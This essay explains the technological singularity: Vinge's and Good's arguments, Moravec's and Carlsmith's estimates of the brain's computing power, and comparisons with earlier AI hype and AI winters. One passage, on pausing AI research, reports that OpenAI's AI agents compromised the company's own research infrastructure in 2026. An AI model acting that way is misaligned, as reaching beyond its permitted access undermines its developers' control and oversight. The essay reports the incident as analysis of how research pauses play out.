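# The technological singularity and its resemblance to the AI hype of the 1970s and 1980s

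## What the singularity prediction says

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than people drive change that people can't foresee or follow. A mathematician used the word for runaway technological progress in the 1950s, and a science-fiction writer tied it to superhuman machines in the 1980s. In July 2026, the heads of two AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, said publicly that the singularity had arrived.

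Critics reply that AI researchers have made similar claims before. Researchers promised thinking machines from the 1950s on, the promises failed in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, and the critics see no reason to treat the latest ones differently. The terms "hype" and "AI winter" come up often in this dispute. Hype is public expectation that exceeds what a technology can deliver in the time promised. A hyped technology can still be valuable. Investors in 1999 badly overpaid for internet companies, but the internet went on to change most businesses. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply because AI has not met expectations.

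Whether there will be a singularity is a separate question from whether the present excitement is hype. Forecasters can make the same mistake about dates as their predecessors and still be right that a singularity will eventually happen. It is also possible that the present wave of AI differs from the earlier ones in every way that matters but still falls well short of a singularity.

### Three claims under one name

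The singularity prediction consists of three claims: computers will match human intelligence, they will then exceed it, and the result will be a break in history beyond which forecasting fails. Vernor Vinge put forward all three in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that popularized the term. Much confusion comes from people defending the first claim while their opponents attack the third.

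Human-level AI is a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Many researchers and companies call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also describes an intermediate stage, a machine that is smarter than the smartest person but by a much smaller margin. Someone could believe this intermediate machine is possible without believing that superintelligence is.

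Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes intelligence exists and that different systems can be compared by how much of it they have. Anyone who rejects this assumption will find even the first claim hard to test, since a program can beat every human at chess and be unable to play draughts. He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a machine might copy what people do and still have no mind. Chalmers does not need to settle that dispute here, because machines with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

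In a 1998 exchange over Vinge's essay, one contributor had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but doubted that anything far smarter would follow soon. The contributor pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not yet used it to make anyone smarter. The contributor conceded that engineers could probably run a human-level machine faster, but Vinge had already warned against confusing speed with depth. He found it hard to believe that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would produce a human insight. He called a mind that is only faster than ours "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for one that differs from ours as ours differs from a dog's.

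The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts the first two claims and doubts the third. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. But in a comment on Vinge the same year, he doubted that the world afterwards would be unpredictable. He reasoned that people will build these machines and can therefore influence what the machines value. Anyone who knows what a powerful agent values can then predict a good deal of what it will do. He also pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make that world a good one.

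That last point is hard to answer, and Vinge did not really hold the extreme position. He spent several pages of his essay on what minds might be like after the singularity, and guessed, for instance, that they would copy and merge parts of themselves.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer, is the first person known to have applied the word to human history. In the memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology and changing ways of life. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

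Ulam gives only that one sentence, an undated paraphrase with no reference to intelligent machines. It comes directly after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. Later writers who list von Neumann as the first prophet of the singularity can therefore credit him with the word and the idea of a break, but not much else.

Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, added intelligent machines to the idea of a singularity. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes his recollection that he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The entry's earliest printed example is a column he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In it he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and complained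 that science fiction writers who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. Vinge called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list he kept on his university web page.

Vinge's 1993 essay was a talk for a symposium run by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute in Westlake, Ohio. According to the foreword of the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted people interested in speculative, far-off ideas. Other contributions dealt with settling the galaxy and with virtual reality. Vinge defined the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw the creation of minds greater than human ones as both its cause and its essence. Without such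 minds, he thought, the accelerating progress von Neumann described would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

He saw four routes to such minds. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that one could fairly call the user superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and its steady improvement was his main reason for expecting the event within about thirty years.

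Vinge called the improvement of human thinking by networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He expected it to reach superhuman intelligence more easily than pure AI would, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He thought the internet was progressing fastest of all the projects he listed. Most people who use the word "singularity" in 2026 mean only the AI route.

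Vinge expected a break, not just a speeding-up, because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. People can try things out in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that could run such trials at much higher speed would open a similar gap, with people on the slow side. The analogy does not establish that another step of that size is possible.

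He described the course of events more specifically than many of his followers. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, and radical ideas would spread faster and become commonplace sooner. The triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and the world might be unrecognisable a month or two later, or even a day or two later. Governments could not prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that bans one only leaves it to a rival.

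He also described how he might be wrong. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up. In 2007 he devoted a talk to the possibility that the Singularity does not happen.

Vinge's essay also addresses the comparison with past hype. It cites private correspondence from Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge responded by committing to a window, 2005 to 2030, so that his thirty-year deadline could not keep moving later. This does not refute Platt, but it gives readers dates against which to check Vinge's prediction.

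Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a wide audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicts future dates by extrapolating steady exponential growth in many technologies, from computer chips to gene sequencing. Vinge's version instead depends on a single cause, the arrival of a greater-than-human intelligence, after which past trends no longer help predict the future.

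Eliezer Yudkowsky sorts believers in the singularity into three schools in a note published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Kurzweil represents accelerating change, Vinge an "event horizon" past which nobody can see, and the statistician I. J. Good an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. The three ideas support each other in their mild forms but tend to contradict each other in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends today's chip trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what Vinge calls unpredictable and assuming that the new minds would not speed up chip design.

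Evidence for one version can therefore be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. Fifty years of smooth improvement in chips is good support for Kurzweil's picture but has little bearing on whether there will be a sudden break. The strong form of Vinge's view holds that one would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as one would have to play as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know its next move. The comparison is fair but limited, because a spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still make a sensible prediction about who will win.

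Chalmers found that people used "singularity" for anything from rapid change with unpredictable consequences to speed and intelligence literally going to infinity. He took the core meaning to be Good's intelligence explosion, which does not require infinite speed or intelligence.

### Two ways of building an intelligent machine

From the 1950s to the 1980s, the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by rules that people write. For example, given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Clara's, a program can work out that Anna is Clara's grandparent, and anyone can check its steps. The method works well where somebody can state the rules. Nobody can write down the rules by which people recognise a cat in a photograph, follow a mumbled sentence or know that a glass will break if it falls, so programmers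 cannot give those rules to a symbolic program.

A neural network, the basis of today's AI, is a system of simple connected units that learns from data. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by the adjustable weights of their connections, adds them up, and passes on a result. The weights start out more or less random. To train a network to label photographs, engineers feed in a photograph, compare the output with the correct label, and have the computer shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of such corrections, the network can label photographs it was not trained on. Nobody writes a rule for recognizing cats, and it is hard to find one in the finished weights. The method needs far more examples and computing power than researchers had in the 1970s.

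The AI programs that disappointed people in the 1970s and 1980s were mostly symbolic. If they failed because people had to write the rules by hand, their failure is weak evidence about machines that learn. But if the problem was that researchers took success on easy problems as a sign that hard ones would soon follow, they could make the same mistake with machines that learn. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and for decades the best-known critic of AI, denied that the brain is a rule-following symbolic system. Chalmers points out that the brain could still be another kind of machine, perhaps one much like a neural network, and that people might then be able to build one.

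### From 1956 to 2026

AI got its name and its start as a field around a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the 1970s the early programs had fallen short of their makers' promises, and the British and American governments cut funding. Money returned in the 1980s, when companies bought expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules, written by hand from the knowledge of human specialists, to a narrow task. That market collapsed towards the end of the decade. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years researchers and investors had switched to neural networks. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a neural network, to the general public in November 2022. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The two earlier waves of confidence each ended in an AI winter. Has the third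 repeated their mistake, and if so, would that be evidence against the singularity itself?

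## The argument from computing power: machines will match the brain

The claim that computers will match human intelligence has an argument behind it that anyone can check with a pencil. Its supporters estimate how fast the brain works, calculate when a computer will be as fast, and expect human-level AI at about that date. The argument has three premises:

1. Some finite number of operations per second is enough to do what the brain does, and researchers can estimate that number.
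2. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a steady rate, so researchers can also estimate when computers will reach the number.
3. Once computers are fast enough, the software will follow.

The first two premises give a date for hardware parity, the point at which a computer can perform as many operations per second as the human brain. They do not address who will write the program or how. Supporters of this argument have mostly been right about the hardware, but it is harder to judge whether they have been right about the software.

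### From the retina to the whole brain

The best-known estimate comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand its function better than that of most of the brain. The retina has about 100 million neurons but sends only about a million fibres to the brain. Each fibre signals either that brightness differs between neighbouring points in one small patch of the image, which marks an edge, or that the patch's brightness has just changed, which marks motion. Engineers had already written programs that did the same for robots, so Moravec could use them to estimate how much computing a retina does.

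The retina handles about ten images a second and makes about a million detections in each, which comes to 10 million detections a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, the usual measure of speed at the time). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole sum is:

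10^6 detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second

That is 100 trillion, a 1 followed by fourteen zeros.

Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions a second is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. He did not mean that a computer this fast could simulate every neuron, since that speed allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, and a single neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second. A critic who objects that neurons are too complicated to simulate would therefore also have to show that the complications affect what the brain can do.

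The weak step is the multiplication by 100,000. It assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much work per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that a program can do that work with as few instructions. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions for each, so matching Deep Blue would take an ordinary computer about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, the figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess. Moravec found this plausible, but he had no separate measurement of it. A tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible, so almost any estimate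 of the brain's power would have passed the test.

### How his figure and his date moved

Moravec had been making such estimates since the 1970s, and he later published a candid history of them, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He began because the PDP-10 computer he was using for robot vision was far too slow to combine the views from two cameras in real time, and so could not come close to doing the work of a whole nervous system.

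| When he made the estimate | Operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, built with an Apollo-scale effort for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the sort of effort that went into the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
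| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

In this table, his predicted date slipped by more than forty years, and the speed he thought necessary rose a hundredfold. A critic could conclude that he kept postponing, but the price he had in mind also changed. In 1974 he was asking when a superpower could build one such machine, and by the 1990s he was asking when a household could afford one. The 1984 date depended on a crash programme that nobody paid for.

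In the late 1970s, Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach 10^12 operations a second in about twenty years. He was right about the machines, since by his own account the largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few times that. But by then he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14. The owners of those supercomputers were using them for physics, and nobody had tested whether 10^12 was enough to match the brain.

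He had reasons for each change. In 1974 he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits. In the 1980s he started from the retina and scaled up to the whole brain by the number of neurons. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That change alone multiplied his estimate by ten.

### How much computing the brain might need

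Other people's estimates varied much more. Vinge recorded the opinions at a workshop on how to build a thinking machine, held in August 1992 by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. The participants generally agreed that a mind does not need living tissue, but they disagreed about the brain's raw computing power. One minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. The majority agreed with Moravec and put hardware parity ten to forty years away, between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people suppose, in which case the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion.

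Moravec put the supercomputers of 1990 at about a billion calculations a second. Based on that figure, the two minorities' estimates of the brain's computing power come to roughly 10^12 and 10^19 operations a second.

Kurzweil used 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* as a cautious estimate, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The most thorough study is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, who has a background in philosophy, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. He counted floating-point operations, which are simple arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications.

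Carlsmith puts the most trust in estimating how much computation it would take to reproduce the brain's signalling. A rough estimate starts with the brain's 100 trillion or so synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each passes on about one signal a second, and one operation is enough to reproduce a signal's effect, the total is 10^14 operations a second, the same as Moravec's estimate. With ten times as many synapses and a hundred operations for each signal, it is 10^17. Carlsmith finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough.

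He also considers an upper limit from physics. The brain runs on a known amount of energy, and erasing information takes a certain minimum, which limits how much computing that involves erasure the brain can do. Partly for this reason, he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain needs more than 10^21 operations a second.

Carlsmith gives less weight to Moravec's method because nobody is sure how many operations would fully reproduce the retina, and the retina may not be typical of the brain. Some newer neural-network models of retinal cells also suggest higher estimates. He adds that his own figures are uncertain, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

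The range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans a factor of ten thousand, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes, but the width matters less here because computers improve by doubling. The factor of 100 between Moravec and Kurzweil is less than seven doublings, which take about seven years if speed doubles every year and about thirteen if it doubles every two. If Moravec was wrong by a factor of a thousand, his date would shift by ten or twenty years. Even the most pessimistic view at the 1992 workshop put hardware parity between 2025 and 2060, provided that computers kept improving.

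Uncertainty about how much computing power it would take to match the brain does little damage to the argument, but the argument does depend on some amount being enough. Carlsmith assumes that a fast enough computer could perform any cognitive task the brain can. The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Vinge mentions as a serious opponent, holds that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. If Penrose is right, comparing the computing power of machines and brains is meaningless.

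### Whether computers kept getting faster

Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. A personal computer in 1997 ran at a little over 100 million instructions per second (MIPS). To reach 10^14 instructions per second, it had to become a million times faster, which takes twenty doublings. These would take until 2017 at one doubling a year, or until 2037 at one every two years. His forecast of "before 2030" for home computers falls between those dates.

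Moravec had a good reply to people who expected the trend to stop. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles explaining why chips could not shrink much further. Chipmakers add impurity atoms to silicon to form the components, and the engineers warned that each component would soon hold so few of these atoms that random variation in their number would put most components out of specification. They also warned that chips would produce more heat than anyone could remove. Chipmakers solved these problems, often with methods that had sat in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up. In 1996 the same worries returned at about 0.1 micrometres. Moravec guessed that new components based on quantum interference would gradually take over. The trend continued as he expected, but today's chips still use transistors.

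Computing hardware has improved roughly as fast as Moravec forecast. In the mid-1980s he predicted that $10,000 would buy 10^13 operations a second by 2020 or 2030, a ten-million-fold improvement on the $10,000 workstations of the 1980s, which provided about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). Carlsmith noted that in 2020 about $10,000 bought a V100, a chip for training neural networks that performs about 10^14 operations a second, ten times Moravec's forecast. Moravec's later forecast, 10^14 for $1,000 by about 2030, was also on course. By the early 2020s, gaming graphics cards of about that speed cost a few thousand dollars at most.

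The comparison slightly overstates the chips' power, because they reach these speeds only on the repetitive arithmetic that neural networks need, while Moravec counted instructions of any kind. A machine also needs enough memory, and quick enough access to it, to keep its processors busy. But these objections lower the estimate by a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred, which is a few years of progress. More expensive machines reached parity sooner. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4 × 10^17 operations a second, had passed even the top of Carlsmith's plausible range by 2020. Matching the pessimists' 1992 figure of 10^19 takes about ten thousand newer chips at 10^15 each, and the large AI companies have many more than that.

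### McCarthy's objection: ideas first

When Moravec made his first estimate in 1974, his colleagues thought him horribly pessimistic. AI researchers' computers ran at about 1 MIPS, a millionth of the speed he said they needed. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, held the orthodox view that existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only ideas. As Moravec remembers it, McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

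*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces a similar remark to a 1977 article, in which McCarthy asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and guessed that it would take "five to 500 years". The range is so wide because McCarthy had no trend to extrapolate. Scientific breakthroughs don't follow a smooth curve the way transistor prices do.

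Moravec answered that researchers had never had the chance to find out. From 1960 to 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brain of an insect. Research budgets for machines shrank as fast as machines got cheaper. AI laboratories had computers costing $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the end of that decade, all of roughly the same speed. After 1990 the power available to AI programs rose, and they began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

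If this is right, the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s are poor evidence about what faster machines can do. Moravec supported the idea with examples from his own field. At 1 MIPS a vision program can track a white line, at 10 it can follow a complicated grey patch, and at 100 it can follow a road. He also cited a theorem-proving program called EQP, which in 1996 settled a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS it would have taken almost five years, probably longer than anyone would have waited.

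Chess, Moravec's favourite exception, is evidence both for and against his argument. Large companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines throughout the period, and the programs improved from feeble play to beating the world champion. Moravec credits a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves the programs could examine, along with a handful of good ideas. But the extra speed improved performance at a task that people already knew how to program, and it brought nobody closer to a program for everything else.

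The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is better evidence for McCarthy. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, a computer would need about 300,000 instructions a second to match it, which a PDP-10 could manage. Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The obstacle was never hardware, but it was partly a lack of measurements, since a wiring map does not include how strongly each connection acts.

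Moravec did describe how he thought faster computers would lead to better software. In 1974 he imagined evolving the algorithms on the growing computer. By 1998 he had a more specific example in programs that read printed text. On 10-MIPS machines, these programs used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best then learned everything that way. He concluded that learning would take over as programs grew too complicated for people to adjust. He expected large computers "at the factory" to do the learning and companies to copy the results into many smaller machines. This is close to how AI companies work now, though he was thinking of robots.

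### A lifetime of operations

Moravec's original argument concerns the speed needed to run a mind. A learning machine also has to acquire its abilities, which takes far more computing. In Carlsmith's example, a network that classifies photographs uses about 10^10 operations per picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. A fairer comparison with a modern AI system therefore starts from all the operations a brain performs while a person grows up and learns.

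If a brain performs 10^14 operations a second, as Moravec estimated, it performs about 10^23 in thirty years (about 10^9 seconds). In principle, a thousand V100 chips, costing about $10 million, could do as many in under two weeks. So by 2020 any large company could afford that much computing, but none had human-level AI. This rules out the simplest version of the claim that software follows hardware, in which the software arrives at about the same time as the hardware.

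In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026).

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Lifetimes in 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 10^23 | 1,000 |
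| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | 10^25 | 10 |
| Carlsmith, top of the plausible range | 10^17 | 10^26 | 1 |

The last column is an upper limit for most of these models, because many used considerably less than 10^26. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the disclosure, relays a clarification that the figure covers all stages of training. A commenter points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the largest models may have used more.

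This is a respectable result for an estimate based on the retina. A PDP-10 running from 1970 to 2000 would have performed about 10^15 operations. Training a model that requires 10^26 operations would have taken it about three trillion years. McCarthy's belief that the machines of the 1970s were fast enough is therefore wrong for every method that has worked so far. It might be right for some method that nobody has found, since the most efficient way to think need not resemble a brain or a neural network.

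The lifetime sum leaves out evolution. A baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, while a neural network starts with random weights. If most of a person's abilities depend on that inheritance, 10^23 is far too low an estimate of the computing needed to make a mind from nothing. Moravec partly answered this objection. He argued that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so much of the detail must come from learning. But even a short genome can take a very long search to find, and nobody knows how much computing would replace that search. It is also unclear how closely a Claude model corresponds to a person. The table doesn't include a machine that everyone agrees matches people at everything, so it can't show how much computing that takes.

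### Whether the software followed

McCarthy seems to have been closer to the truth about the importance of ideas. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms, more than extra computing, have driven the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of writing. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a second stage that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, such as a correct solution. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than the company's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. This pattern could not have been predicted from a chart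 of computer speeds, though small differences in the scores mean little because Anthropic did not test all the models under the same conditions.

Yet good ideas in this field turn out to depend on hardware. Researchers have to try an algorithm to learn whether it works, and trying it takes computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

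(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

In this model, doubling the computing while the labour stays the same makes progress about 37 per cent faster. Doubling only the labour makes it about 46 per cent faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. The exponents are only one analyst's guess, but the general shape is reasonable because AI research needs both people to come up with good ideas and computers to test them. Kaplan emphasises algorithms but still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

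Some ideas even look worthless on a small machine. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, such as mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of a network work on each input. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25, though these numbers are only illustrative. Some innovations do harm at small scale. This is a problem for McCarthy's plan of getting the Einsteins first, because an Einstein of 1977 could have had one of these ideas, tested it on a 1-MIPS computer and reasonably given it up.

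The record therefore supports a modest version of the claim that software follows hardware. Without cheap computing, almost nobody could have found or tested the methods that now work. But the record doesn't show that the date of human-level AI can be predicted from computer speeds alone. Supercomputers passed 10^14 operations a second in the mid-2000s, and ChatGPT came out in 2022. Nobody could have predicted a delay of that length from Moravec's calculation, or ruled out one three times as long.

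In 1993 Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect human-level AI before hardware matched the brain's power. He guessed that writing the software would involve many false starts, in which case thinking machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

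## The argument that machines which match us will soon surpass us

A computer that matched a person at everything would be one more capable worker. The classic argument that machines would then leave people far behind comes from I. J. Good. According to an extract on the e-book site Bookmate, Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote mostly about how brains might store meanings and memories, because he thought engineers would have to understand more about the brain or about thought before they could build such a machine. The argument itself has four steps:

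1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave out this condition.

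There is a gap between the last two steps, because a machine that can design better machines than people can may not be able to design one better than itself. Chalmers fills it by arguing that if people designed the first machine, it is within the range of human design, so any designer that can improve on the best human design can also improve on that machine. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, as long as the more intelligent machine is always the better designer. But it does not show how large each improvement will be or how long it will take.

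Good also compared the machine with "any man however clever", but it takes a company with thousands of specialists to design a modern chip or AI system. A machine could surpass each specialist and still be worse at the job than the company. The usual reply is that the owner of one such machine can run many copies of it. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed such rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers.

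### Chalmers's three steps

Good started with a machine that was already far beyond people. Chalmers starts lower, and splits the argument so that an opponent has to say which part is wrong:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI that is smarter than the smartest person.
3. If there is AI that is smarter than the smartest person, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence.

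"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon afterwards" means within decades. These are much looser than the dates most believers give, and he chose them so that the argument would not depend on anyone's forecast.

For the first step, he argued that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He did not base this step on computer speeds, since he thought software was the bigger obstacle. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. An opponent can answer that evolution needed an enormous history, or enormous luck, that nobody can repeat.

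The second step depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to get more intelligent children. Simulating a brain has the same problem, because making the copy more exact doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading AI systems all come from machine learning, so if one of them reaches human level, this step looks fairly safe. Anyone who rejects it has to hold that human intelligence is at or near a limit, either of what is possible or of what people can create, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had brought us just to that limit.

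The third step, the intelligence explosion, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. Most of the serious objections are to this thesis.

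All three steps hold only "absent defeaters". When Chalmers gave an early version as a talk, the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he would not define his levels of AI and that a defeater seemed to be anything that might get in the way. That would have made the argument empty, since anything happens if nothing prevents it. Chalmers answered both complaints in the published paper, which defines the levels and restricts defeaters to whatever stops an intelligent system from using an ability it has. A war, an energy shortage or a ban could do this, as could a lack of interest in building the next machine, whether among people or the machines themselves. Chalmers thought decisions not to go ahead were the most likely defeaters. If smarter machines turned out to be impossible to design, that would make the argument wrong rather than count as a defeater.

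When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. AI companies have since found it hard even to pause. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes what happened after the company discovered in July that its AI agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and in August it restricted its Astra models to more secure systems. Its researchers' use of computing for this kind of work on Astra-class models fell by another 59 per cent in a week, but they moved to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. When a defeater covers only one model or one company, most of the work moves elsewhere.

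### Two years, one year, six months

Vinge distinguished a mind that is only faster than ours from one that is better, and each kind has its own version of the explosion. In the speed version, which Solomonoff set out in 1985, human-level machines design faster chips, run on them, and so design the next chips sooner. In Yudkowsky's 1996 summary, computing speed doubles every two years of work, so once machines do the work, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The machines in this version never have better ideas than human engineers would have had. In the intelligence version, each machine is a better designer than the last, even if it works no faster.

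Whether an explosion occurs depends on how long each redesign takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first takes two years.

| Each redesign takes | First ten redesigns | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | Just under 4 years | Infinitely many within 4 years |
| Nine-tenths as long | 13 years | Infinitely many within 20 years |
| Equally long | 20 years | One every two years, for ever |
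| A tenth longer | 32 years | Slower and slower |
| Twice as long | 2,046 years | Almost nothing further |

The sum in the top row, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches 4 but never exceeds it. If each redesign takes r times as long as the last and r is less than 1, infinitely many fit into 2/(1 − r) years. Changing r from 0.9 to 1.1 is therefore enough to turn a runaway into a slowdown. Nobody can work out which will happen from the definition of intelligence.

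The infinity can't be literal, because the twenty-first redesign in the top row would have to take only one minute, including any testing. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, but argues that human thinking is probably nowhere near them, so a process that stopped at those limits could still go far beyond us.

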